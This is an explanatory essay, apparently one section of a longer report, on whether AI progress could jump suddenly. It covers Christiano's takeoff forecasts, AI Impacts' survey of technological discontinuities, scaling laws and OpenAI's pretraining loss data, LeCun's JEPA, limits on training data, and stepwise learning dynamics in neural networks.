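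BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano said in the second lecture that there was no evidence progress would slow within four years. He expects it to speed up mainly because AI is beginning to do AI research, a feedback loop that doesn't depend on finding a missing algorithm. On a podcast that month, summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he saw a reasonable chance that AI would be much better than people at almost everything within a year.

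If that happened and the economy responded quickly, world output would double in a year without having doubled in the previous four. The takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own test, and the gradual view's prediction of years of obvious economic warning would be wrong, even if every measure of AI ability improved smoothly.

### What past technologies did

AI Impacts tried to check Christiano's historical generalisation about jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The researchers started with technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, which they found through their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. For each technology, they chose measures with usable historical data, decided what the past trend was, and compared each new data point with it.

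They measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equalled, as with the chess programs. They counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large". They called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to stand out.

Across 38 trends, they found 63 events that produced jumps. Ten produced a robust jump equal to more than a century of progress on at least one measure, and the other 53 produced smaller or less robust jumps. Robust large jumps appeared in 12 of the 38 trends and accounted for an average of 14 percent of a trend's total progress.

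Nuclear weapons are the best-known case. Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, estimated that the jump in explosive power per unit of weight equaled about 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Explosives had doubled in power less than twice in 1,100 years, and the first nuclear weapons added more than eleven doublings at once. At two doublings per 1,100 years, eleven would take about 6,000 years. The later survey gives about 7,000. If Grace had assumed linear rather than exponential progress, the estimate would have been millions of years. AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence is weak.

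Other cases depend just as heavily on such choices. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure standing at the time. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a fitted curve whose growth rate keeps rising.

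The type of measure seems to matter too. Of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building, 11 contained a jump equal to a century or more of progress, compared with none of the six that tracked something closer to a product's whole purpose. Six is a small sample, but the pattern fits Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee argument, in which he expects jumps mainly in qualities that nobody is directly trying to improve.

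The researchers picked cases that looked abrupt, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. They also studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside those periods.

### Whether the record applies to AI

The survey includes two measures of AI, chess ratings and the error rate in image recognition. The jump in chess ratings was less than ten years, and AlexNet did not produce a jump of more than ten years in image recognition either. However, the image recognition result is based on only two years of earlier competition data, which is very little for estimating a trend.

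Grace lists reasons why AI might be more prone to sudden jumps than other technologies. For instance, software seems open to groundbreaking insights, and people can use a new algorithm without first building a factory. AI Impacts later examined several such arguments and found none strong enough to raise the odds of a jump above the low rate for technology in general.

According to one of these arguments, a new kind of machine can start high on some measure. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build smaller ones first. AI Impacts replies that such measures are usually unimportant. If AGI suddenly had some economically revolutionary trait, broader measures, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would also jump, which they rarely do.

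Another argument for sudden jumps is that machines have uneven skills. A driverless car has to match people at every part of driving before it can replace them, so by then it may be far better than they are at some parts, such as noticing bicycles. AI Impacts answers that one kind of machine often replaces another, yet large jumps are still rare. New machines also usually work alongside people before they replace them.

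The low rate of hundred-year jumps is less reassuring than it looks, because AI is only about 70 years old and a jump that large would exceed all the progress the field has ever made. A ten-year jump would be alarming enough, since it would equal the progress from 2016, before the transformer, to 2026. Sixteen of the survey's 38 trends contained at least one robust jump of more than ten years. Many of those trends cover centuries, so the chance in any single decade is much lower, but the survey does not suggest that a dangerous jump in AI would be extraordinary.

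### How long until the next transformer?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AGI isn't necessarily far away, even if language models can't become AGI. He is responding to sceptics who accept that progress depends on new ideas and take comfort from it, because they think the need for a new idea puts AGI far off. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but not language models. The missing idea would then be about as big as the transformer, and Alexander asks how long ideas of that size usually take to arrive.

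The answer comes from Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. Here, the thing that has lasted is the wait since the last big idea. If today is equally likely to fall anywhere within the whole wait, and *T* years have already passed, then the chance that the wait ends within the next *t* years is

P = t / (T + t)

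The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote. The chance of an equally large advance is therefore 3/(9 + 3), or 25 percent, within three years and 50 percent within nine. The table applies the same formula to other entries in Alexander's list of landmark discoveries.

| Last advance of the required size | Years since | Chance within 3 years | Wait for a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
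| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 5% | 20 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16% | 5 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 25% | 3 years |
| Long reasoning before answering, 2024 | 2 | 60% | 8 months |

The estimate depends almost entirely on which row one picks. Under the same rule, someone who thinks AI needs an idea on the scale of layered neural networks gets 5 percent, while LeCun's position gets 25 percent. Byrnes's missing algorithm would belong near the top of the table. The list also reflects hindsight, and adding the 1986 work that made backpropagation popular would split its longest gap in two.

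The exact form of the rule matters less over such a short period. If big ideas arrived at a constant rate with a typical wait of nine years, the chance of one within three years would be 21 percent. History doesn't clearly contradict the rule either. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have given even odds of an equally big advance by 1985. The next entry on the list came in 2010, but the rule gives a 21 percent chance of a wait at least that long.

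A better answer for sceptics is that an advance as important as the transformer may not be the one AGI needs. The rule counts any idea of that importance, including one that improves video or robotics but doesn't remove the obstacle to AGI. If only one such idea in three would remove it, the 25 percent chance falls to about 8 percent. Ideas may also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Alexander replies that the number of researchers usually grows enough to compensate, and has grown unusually fast in AI, so he expects the wait to be shorter than the rule suggests.

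### Would a new method continue the old trend?

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the first transformer product to succeed commercially. Alexander thinks most of that time went into scaling up, which developers have now done. In 2030, a laboratory that believed in a new method could immediately give it enormous amounts of compute.

Alexander uses this to argue that a new idea would cause little delay, but the case for a sudden leap depends on the same hardware overhang. Suppose laboratories multiply their compute by ten every two years, and someone finds a method that needs a hundredth of the compute for the same result. If they could move all their hardware to it immediately, they would be four years ahead of the old trend. They would end up on the trend only if the old method had already stalled for four years, or if the new one started out weak and improved gradually.

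Alexander expects something like that stall. Laboratories have little reason to gamble on new methods while language models still improve with scale. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try proposals they already have, and then progress from where it left off, at the same rate. This is hard to reconcile with the Lindy estimate, which is based on a steady search for new methods even while scaling works. Alexander's forecast also depends on one of the existing proposals working.

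Gwern made a similar objection in the discussion of the Yudkowsky–Christiano debate. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, had pointed out that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well a model predicts text. Gwern replied that such trends are stacks of S-shaped curves, one for each method, and that progress stops if nobody finds the next curve. For instance, Go programs built on an older search method had stagnated before AlphaGo, and would not have beaten the champions without the new method. Gwern added that the test score can't be used to predict when a model will become useful, and that nobody could have known in advance that a model scoring 0.80 would be useful and one scoring 0.90 largely useless.

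Yudkowsky accused gradualists of relying on smooth trends that have no known connection to the abilities people worry about. Christiano replied that he was willing to forecast those abilities too, measured by jobs done, money earned or any benchmark Yudkowsky chose. He added that a critic who can't name a measure has no competing prediction.

The AI Impacts survey has some evidence on whether progress continues at the old rate after a new method arrives. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new class of materials appeared in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Airspeed records rose by 16 miles per hour a year before 1956 and by 129 afterwards. The annual increase in land speed records went from 1.8 miles per hour to 164 around the time jet-propelled cars arrived. The researchers were looking for abrupt cases, so these are probably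 extreme. Even so, a similar change of slope in AI progress would fit Christiano's picture of two crossing curves, but it would make Alexander's forecast badly wrong, because he extends the current trend at its current rate.

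## The view that self-supervised learning is the route to human-level AI

Byrnes and the sceptics whom Alexander answers think that AI still lacks an important idea. Other researchers think the main ingredient of human-level AI is self-supervised learning, which the field has had for years. These researchers disagree with one another about what a model should predict. Some want to keep scaling up next-word prediction, while LeCun wants models to learn from video and predict abstract features of what comes next, not words or pixels.

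### Why prediction might be enough

Byrnes made the general case in 2019, in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, when GPT-2 was the standard example of a language model. He argued that prediction is closely related to understanding. An expert at a lecture in their own field can often finish the professor's sentences, while someone who is lost can predict little beyond more jargon. The brain makes such predictions constantly, which is why orange juice is a shock to someone who expected water.

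Byrnes also thought that people learn mainly this way. In most cultures, children have learned largely by watching adults who paid them little attention. Babies understand a lot about the world before they can control their hands well enough to experiment on it. Some children start talking late and then speak in full sentences almost immediately, which would be odd if they learned by trial and error. This evidence is informal, and Byrnes accepted that rewards and interaction matter too.

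Self-supervised learning also gives a model more to learn from. Nobody has to label the data, and LeCun stresses that each example provides far more feedback than a label or a reward does. A label that puts a picture into one of 1,000 categories carries at most 10 bits of information. The result of a Go game carries at most one bit, even if the program made 100 moves to get it. A word from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to 15.6 bits, so a passage of 1,000 words can carry up to 15,600. A trained model gains less because it can already predict most of the words, but at a loss of 1.84 nats per word, it would still get about 2,650 bits from the passage.

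LeCun compares intelligence to a cake, with self-supervised learning as the cake itself, supervised learning (training on human labels) as the icing, and reinforcement learning as the cherry. This fairly represents how much information each method supplies, but some bits are more useful than others. One bit of feedback on whether a proof is correct may be more useful to a model than thousands of bits about which synonym an author preferred.

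In his post, Byrnes considered a system trained only by self-supervised learning. Training would produce a model of the world, and developers would then build an interface for asking it questions. He thought this was a real possibility but far from certain, and he saw an obvious flaw in that a text predictor naturally gives the answer a fallible person would give rather than the true one.

The post offers less support for a steep takeoff. Byrnes guessed that AGI would soon follow the right architectures, but he gave no argument for this. His open questions included the effect on takeoff speed and whether a world model can keep getting richer or will stop improving after it has understood its first 300,000 journal articles. He later added a note that he was no longer excited about this direction.

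### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* followed OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3 in May 2020. In its strong form, the hypothesis holds that researchers need only one architecture that they can apply to everything and keep enlarging. Larger versions trained on varied data will develop sophisticated behaviour because it is the easiest way to do well on many tasks at once. Gwern thought DeepMind held a weaker form, in which scale helps but researchers must still find the right algorithm for each part of the brain.

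GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and the same training task. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had trained it to do. Gwern follows a model through training, and measures its average error in bits per character, to explain how next-word prediction could lead to this ability.

| Error, bits per character | What the model's text is like |
|---|---|
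| 8 | Random characters |
| About 5 | Gibberish with the right mix of letters and spaces |
| 3 to 4 | Real words and punctuation, but no meaning |
| About 2 | Sentences that start to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Passages that sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | The level people reach at the same task |

A language model's early gains in prediction are large and easy, while later ones are tiny but require much more understanding. Gwern gives the example "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A model that doesn't understand pronouns and guesses between "he" and "she" loses one bit here, which is only 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Forgetting that someone in a story died ten sentences ago raises the average loss far less, because such errors are so rare. Gwern concludes that gaining the last fractions of a bit requires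 most of what people call intelligence, and that a model able to predict text as well as a person would have to understand what people understand.

Gwern had long found this argument logical but unconvincing. It shows that a good enough predictor would be intelligent, but not that training one is feasible. Training might need more text than exists, or the model might spend its capacity on trivia and never learn to reason. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind. A sceptical post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, argues that enthusiasts still had no idea how close they were to a good enough predictor. They expected the next increase in scale to bring a real gain in intelligence mainly because the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had brought one.

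The scaling hypothesis also conflicts with the idea that progress depends on finding the right architecture. Gwern thinks older recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, would probably have worked too, and that the transformer mostly made training more efficient. GPT-3 took only about twice the compute OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program. Gwern quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that the ideas already existed and that the field had lacked data, compute and the "conviction" to combine them. If Gwern and Sutskever are right, GPT-3 drew on a hardware overhang that had existed for some time.

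### Predicting features instead of pixels

LeCun agrees that prediction is the main way to learn, but *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he was still calling large language models a dead end. One of his arguments, described in *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* (Financial Express), is that a teenager can learn the basics of driving in about 20 hours because they already know how objects behave. By 17, they have also spent roughly 100,000 waking hours learning about the world, mostly without teaching, and LeCun wants machines to have a similar foundation.

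He also argues that a model writing one token at a time accumulates errors. If each token has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the answer, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 percent chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. This calculation assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. Models that reason at length do correct some of their mistakes, and the long proofs that AI produced in 2026 would be very hard to explain otherwise.

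In 2022 LeCun introduced an alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), to deal with the fact that most details of a video are unpredictable. Suppose a film shows a car passing a tree, and one pixel among the leaves is equally likely to be black (0) or white (100) in the next frame. A model that minimises its squared error will predict 50, a grey that never occurs. Across the whole tree this produces a blur, and the model uses much of its capacity on leaves.

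A JEPA system predicts a summary of the hidden part of the video instead of its pixels. An encoder, a network that summarises its input, turns the visible part of the video into a list of numbers called features. A second encoder does the same for the hidden part. A third network, the predictor, estimates the hidden part's features from the visible part's. The loss is the distance between the predicted features and the real ones. The encoders can leave out the leaves and keep the position of the car, since only predictable features help lower the loss.

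This can cause collapse, in which both encoders turn every video into the same list of numbers, so prediction is perfect but the system has learned nothing. Contrastive learning prevents collapse by training on mismatched pairs. JEPA developers instead make the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first, or add a penalty when the features do not vary enough. Progress is also harder to measure when a model learns which features to predict. Researchers can compare two language models by their loss on the same text, but a JEPA model may have a low loss because it predicts well or because its features are easy to predict.

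The best-known result from 2025 is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released that June, while LeCun was its chief AI scientist. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how robot arms should pick up and place objects in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. After so much watching, the model needed only a few days of practice. This supports LeCun's point about the teenager, although picking up a cup is much easier than driving.

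The results from 2026 are mixed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that papers from LeCun's circle in late May supported JEPA's training target but also showed that current models remain brittle. According to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (2026), a study published by LeCun and Randall Balestriero on 29 October found that a small model with good training data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. If that holds widely, it would be a very large gain in efficiency. But a better representation of the world is useful only if a system can act on it, and JEPA systems have done nothing comparable to what language models do in software or mathematics.

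LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years and started AMI Labs in Paris. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reported in March 2026 that the company had raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would start with fundamental research and would not have a product within three months or revenue within six. In a September talk at a computer vision conference, covered by Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, LeCun still argued against predicting pixels. The company has not yet shown that its method scales as next-word prediction did.

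LeCun does not expect a sudden leap even if JEPA succeeds. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, he said that AGI would not be an event and that progress towards it would be gradual. In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he has also dismissed the fears that often go with a steep takeoff.

### Why prediction alone gives a smooth curve

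If next-word prediction is the right route, scaling it up should bring gradual gains in prediction. Early scaling laws had an exponent α of about 0.05. To halve the reducible loss at that exponent, a developer must multiply compute by

2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 ≈ 1,050,000

A laboratory that quadrupled its compute every year would take ten years to halve its reducible loss, which would fall steadily by 6.7 percent each year. With an exponent of 0.15, the halving would take a little over three years, but the loss would fall just as smoothly.

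The two exponents differ partly because researchers fit the curve in different ways. Gwern uses a formula from the GPT-3 paper, in which *C* is compute in petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day):

L = 2.57 · C^(−0.048)

The formula has no term for irreducible loss, so it treats all of the loss as removable. Formulas that first subtract the irreducible loss usually have larger exponents. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula predicts a loss of 1.73. With a thousand times as much compute, it predicts 1.24.

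GPT-3's loss was about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, though Gwern believed it had halved. Gwern's figure of 3.3 for GPT-2's loss is in bits, while the formula uses natural logarithms, which put the loss at about 2.3. The correction strengthens Gwern's broader point, because an even smaller improvement in prediction came with a large change in what the model could do.

Loss can fall smoothly with compute and still fall unevenly over the years. The best evidence on this is in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI's chief scientist published in November. It reports the losses of 13 OpenAI models after pretraining and before any tuning, measured on text that they had not trained on. The figures use data from OpenAI's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022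 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

OpenAI's progress in pretraining roughly plateaued for a time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, including the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

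This is close to the pattern the original claim predicts, with years of little change followed by rapid improvement. The cause is less clear. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same graph with compute on the x-axis, but OpenAI has not published one. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. OpenAI mainly credits long-term research and investment in compute, with some help from automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The company does not credit any single new architecture.

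The plateau may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how it divides text into tokens. If newer models use longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token can stay level while the model improves. With tokens 10 percent longer, for example, a loss of 0.91 per token would represent a 9 percent better prediction of the same text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the whole graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set is small.

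### What could still make ability jump

A smooth fall in loss can produce a steep rise in ability if a task has a threshold. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete 0.6 percent of such proofs. At 99 percent accuracy it will complete 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent it will complete 90 percent, so a developer who looked only at finished proofs would see a sudden breakthrough.

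OpenAI's account of its models is consistent with this picture. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and important results began to arrive one after another after it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects new abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

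Thresholds like these make individual abilities hard to forecast, but they need not all occur at the same loss. If thousands of tasks have thresholds spread across the range of losses, a model will gain a few abilities at a time and its average ability will rise gradually. A steep takeoff requires many important tasks to share a threshold, or progress on one task, such as AI research, to speed up progress on the rest.

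Because the lowest possible loss is unknown, late progress could look slower than it is. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* summarizes Pachocki's caveats, including his expectation that small improvements in loss will mean larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the limit of what anyone could predict. If that limit were 0.60, falls from 0.90 to 0.85 and from 0.70 to 0.65 would look the same on OpenAI's graph, but the first would remove a sixth of the reducible loss and the second would remove half.

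A much more data-efficient method could also break the pattern. A child hears about 100 million words by early adolescence, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many. This comparison ignores what the child sees and does and what evolution contributed, so nobody knows how much of the gap a better method could close. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a method that made compute a hundred times more effective would lower the reducible loss by only 21 percent. A new method could cause a leap by itself only if it changed the exponent or did something that loss does not measure.

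The other possibility is feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki warns that AI research could follow the same path as mathematics and produce a flood of basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, because simple ideas have often gone unnoticed for years. He says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models. Prediction would still improve smoothly with compute, but methods and budgets would change much faster.

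### Whether the text will run out

The scaling law assumes that data grows along with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that developers make the best use of additional compute by increasing model size and data at about the same rate, so data should grow as the square root of compute. A million times the compute therefore requires a thousand times the text, or 15 quadrillion tokens if we start from Llama 3's 15 trillion.

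Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. Halving the loss would require fifty times the central estimate. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over the same data are almost as good as new data, but even with four passes, developers would need about twelve times as much text as they have.

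LeCun's answer is to use video. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes per second. This comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large language model. Much of the visual data is repetitive, though, and Byrnes noted in 2019 that people can be perfectly intelligent without sight or hearing. Video may be a good source of common sense about objects but not necessary for intelligence in general.

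Synthetic data, text that models write for other models to learn from, is the other main answer, but it can harm the models trained on it. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that rare content disappeared first and quality then collapsed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that developers could avoid this by keeping the human text and adding synthetic text to it.

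Even when synthetic data does no harm, it may add no information. A model that rephrases what it has read may make the facts easier to learn, but it cannot discover new ones this way. Checking the model's output can add information. If a model writes 1,000 proofs and a program keeps the 20 that are correct, the next model can learn from them something that the first did not reliably know. Synthetic data should therefore extend scaling furthest in mathematics and programming, where programs can easily check answers, and help least in subjects where people must judge them.

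### Whether imitation stops near human knowledge

Even unlimited text might not be enough to reach human-level AI if a model can learn from it only what the people who wrote it knew. Byrnes has moved towards this view since 2019. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects language models to fall short of superintelligence even with other kinds of data or reinforcement learning on checkable answers. He adds that it should become clear quite soon whether he is right.

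Training a model to predict human text may not, on its own, limit the model to human-level ability. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023 that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factor the number, which is much harder than multiplying. Training therefore rewards abilities that the writer never needed, although a model will not necessarily acquire them.

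A chess experiment shows a more modest way for a model to outperform the people it imitates. Zhang and colleagues, in *Transcendence* (2024), trained a transformer only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and it played at about 1,500 when it chose its most likely moves. Weak players make different mistakes. If 40 percent of them find the best move and the rest choose many different bad ones, the most likely move is the best one, and a model that always chooses it will outplay them. This works only where enough people already get the answer right, so it can't take a model much beyond the crowd's combined knowledge.

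Reinforcement learning can go further because the reward does not depend on what a person would have written. The mathematical results of 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, show that systems built on language models have gone beyond existing human knowledge in at least one field. Byrnes's ceiling is therefore wrong if it means that such systems cannot discover anything important.

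The timing of OpenAI's results also suggests that better prediction and reinforcement learning depend on each other. Reinforcement learning can only reward a success if the model sometimes produces one. If a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts will give it about ten successes to learn from. If it succeeds once in a billion, they will almost certainly give it none. A small improvement in pretraining could raise the success rate from the lower level to the higher one, and reinforcement learning could then improve the model quickly. OpenAI may have changed other things in the same upgrade, so the results do not prove that lower loss was responsible.

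Byrnes can still point to work that can't be checked automatically. His example of something language models will never do is found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. The reward for that would come only once per company, after years of work. Success in mathematics is weak evidence that current methods can learn from such slow and rare feedback.

Sutskever, whose conviction about scale Gwern had quoted, now puts less emphasis on it. In March 2023 he argued that next-word prediction could surpass people, because a model that understood people well enough could work out what a person of far greater insight would say. In December 2024, after leaving OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, he told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh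 Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. OpenAI's figures have since shown that pretraining could still bring more improvement than these remarks suggested.

His main complaint in 2025 was that models generalize much worse than people, and that more scale may not fix this. He expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years. Copies could take up different jobs and pool what they learned, which he thought might cause very rapid economic growth even without AI that improves its own design.

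## Whether neural networks learn in jumps

Scaling laws describe the average loss of finished models, but while a single network trains, its ability at a task can stay flat for a long time and then rise quickly, without anyone finding a new idea. This happens even in a network so small that a few lines of algebra describe its whole training.

### Why a simple network waits before it learns

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks whose units only multiply and add. In the smallest such network with two layers, the first layer multiplies the input by a weight *a* and the second multiplies the result by a weight *b*, so the whole network multiplies its input by *ab*. Suppose the right answer is always *s* times the input. The loss is then proportional to (s − ab)², and gradient descent changes the two weights at these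 rates:

da/dt = b(s − ab)/τ

db/dt = a(s − ab)/τ

Here *t* is training time, and τ is a constant that grows as the learning rate shrinks. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so both change slowly when they are close to zero and would never change if both were exactly zero.

Saxe and colleagues assume that the two weights start out equal, a reasonable simplification when both start very small. If *u* stands for the product *ab*, then u = a², which changes at the rate 2a · da/dt. Substituting the first equation gives

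du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ

The factor *u* makes learning slow at the start, and the factor (s − u) makes it slow at the end. Solving the equation gives the time the network needs to get from its starting value u₀ to any later value:

t = (τ / 2s) · ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

The table shows the result for s = 1 and a start of 0.001.

| Training time | Strength learned, *u* | Loss, as a share of the loss at *u* = 0 |
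|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 99.8% |
| 1τ | 0.007 | 98.5% |
| 2τ | 0.05 | 90% |
| 3τ | 0.29 | 51% |
| 4τ | 0.75 | 6% |
| 5τ | 0.96 | 0.2% |

The network reaches half strength at about 3.5τ if it starts at 0.001. Starting a thousand times smaller, at 0.000001, doubles that time to about 6.9τ, but the rise from 10 to 90 percent still takes 2.2τ.

A network with a single weight *w* has no plateau. Its weight changes at the rate (s − w)/τ, which is largest at the beginning. If the weight starts at zero, it gets 63 percent of the way to *s* by time τ. The two-layer network has a plateau because it multiplies two small numbers.

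During the plateau, *u* grows quickly, though the loss barely reflects it. Over the first 2τ, *u* increases about sevenfold in every interval of length τ, so its logarithm rises in an almost straight line. Someone who could measure *u* could therefore anticipate the jump.

Real data contain patterns of different strengths, and the time needed to learn a pattern is roughly proportional to 1/*s*, where *s* is its strength. From a start of 0.001, a pattern of strength 1 reaches half strength at 3.5τ, one of strength 0.5 at 6.2τ and one of strength 0.25 at 11τ. This assumes that the patterns don't interfere with one another. Saxe and colleagues trained simulated networks from small random weights on 32 items whose features came from a branching tree, and found that the formula matched the results well. They also found that a network with nonlinear units learned in much the same way, although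 they expected this to depend on the task.

### How many steps add up to a smooth curve

A network that learned three patterns would show three drops in its loss, but a large model learns so many things that the drops blur together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one theory of this, the quantisation model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. The theory treats a model's ability as a collection of separate skills, each of which may appear abruptly. The total loss still falls smoothly because some skills are useful far more often than others.

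Suppose a model learns its skills one at a time, each instantly, and the *k*th skill removes an amount of loss proportional to 1/k². The share of removable loss left is 39 percent after one skill, 5.8 percent after 10, 0.6 percent after 100, and 0.06 percent after 1,000. The first few skills make visible steps in the loss curve, but the 101st removes only 1 percent of what remains. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the later part of the curve is almost a straight line, which is the shape of a scaling law. So a smooth loss curve isn't evidence that a model learns each skill gradually.

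For *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and tracked the words it produced. At one point its output shifted from fragments to proper words, with no matching change in the loss curve. The quantisation model would predict this result, though one tiny model is little evidence about large ones.

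### Self-supervised learning, one component at a time

Self-supervised learning can produce the same S-shaped curve without a second layer. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, studied joint-embedding methods, which are closely related to LeCun's JEPA. These methods take two views of the same image, such as two random crops, and train a network to give both views nearly the same list of numbers, called an embedding. The loss also penalises embeddings that vary too little from image to image, which prevents collapse.

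For a simplified version of one such method, Barlow Twins, Simon and colleagues worked out the training of a linear model exactly. If the initial weights are small, the strength λ of each component of the embedding follows the equation

dλ/dt = 8γλ(1 − λ)

where γ measures how strongly the two views share that component. This is the equation for the two-layer network with a different constant. The model has only one layer of weights, but the loss multiplies the embeddings of the two views, and both embeddings come from the same weights. The weights therefore end up multiplied by themselves, and the model learns slowly while they are small.

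They tested the result on 500 small photographs, with two crops of each and an embedding of ten numbers. The loss fell from about 10 in steps of about 1, as the model learned one component after another. A network with a hidden layer of 2,048 units learned in the same way. So did ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, when they trained it with Barlow Twins and two other methods, SimCLR and VICReg.

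Those runs started from unusually small weights. With ordinary starting weights and learning rates, the steps were less distinct, and with Barlow Twins and VICReg the network seemed to learn a few components at a time. A fourth method, BYOL, did not show steps in the first attempt.

This is good evidence that some self-supervised networks learn in steps, but each step is small, adding one component to an embedding that may have hundreds. The experiments used images, so next-word prediction may work differently. Simon and colleagues think that developers could shorten training with a method that puts more emphasis on the slowest components. If so, the plateaus are partly due to shortcomings in current training methods.

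### Induction heads

Language models also have a well-studied jump. Each attention layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which draw information from earlier text in different ways. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) and found that one type of head forms abruptly.

An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again, the head raises the probability of "Dursley". The induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer, which marks each position with the token before it. The induction head then searches these marks for the current token.

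The researchers linked induction heads to in-context learning, which is a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. They measured it as the difference between the loss on the 50th token of a passage and the loss on the 500th. The difference was below 0.15 nats until a model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, and it reached about 0.4 by 5 billion. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gave the 500th token one and a half times the probability it gave the 50th. The difference then stayed about the same for the rest of training, and it was similar in models of very different sizes. Models with only one layer, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such jump.

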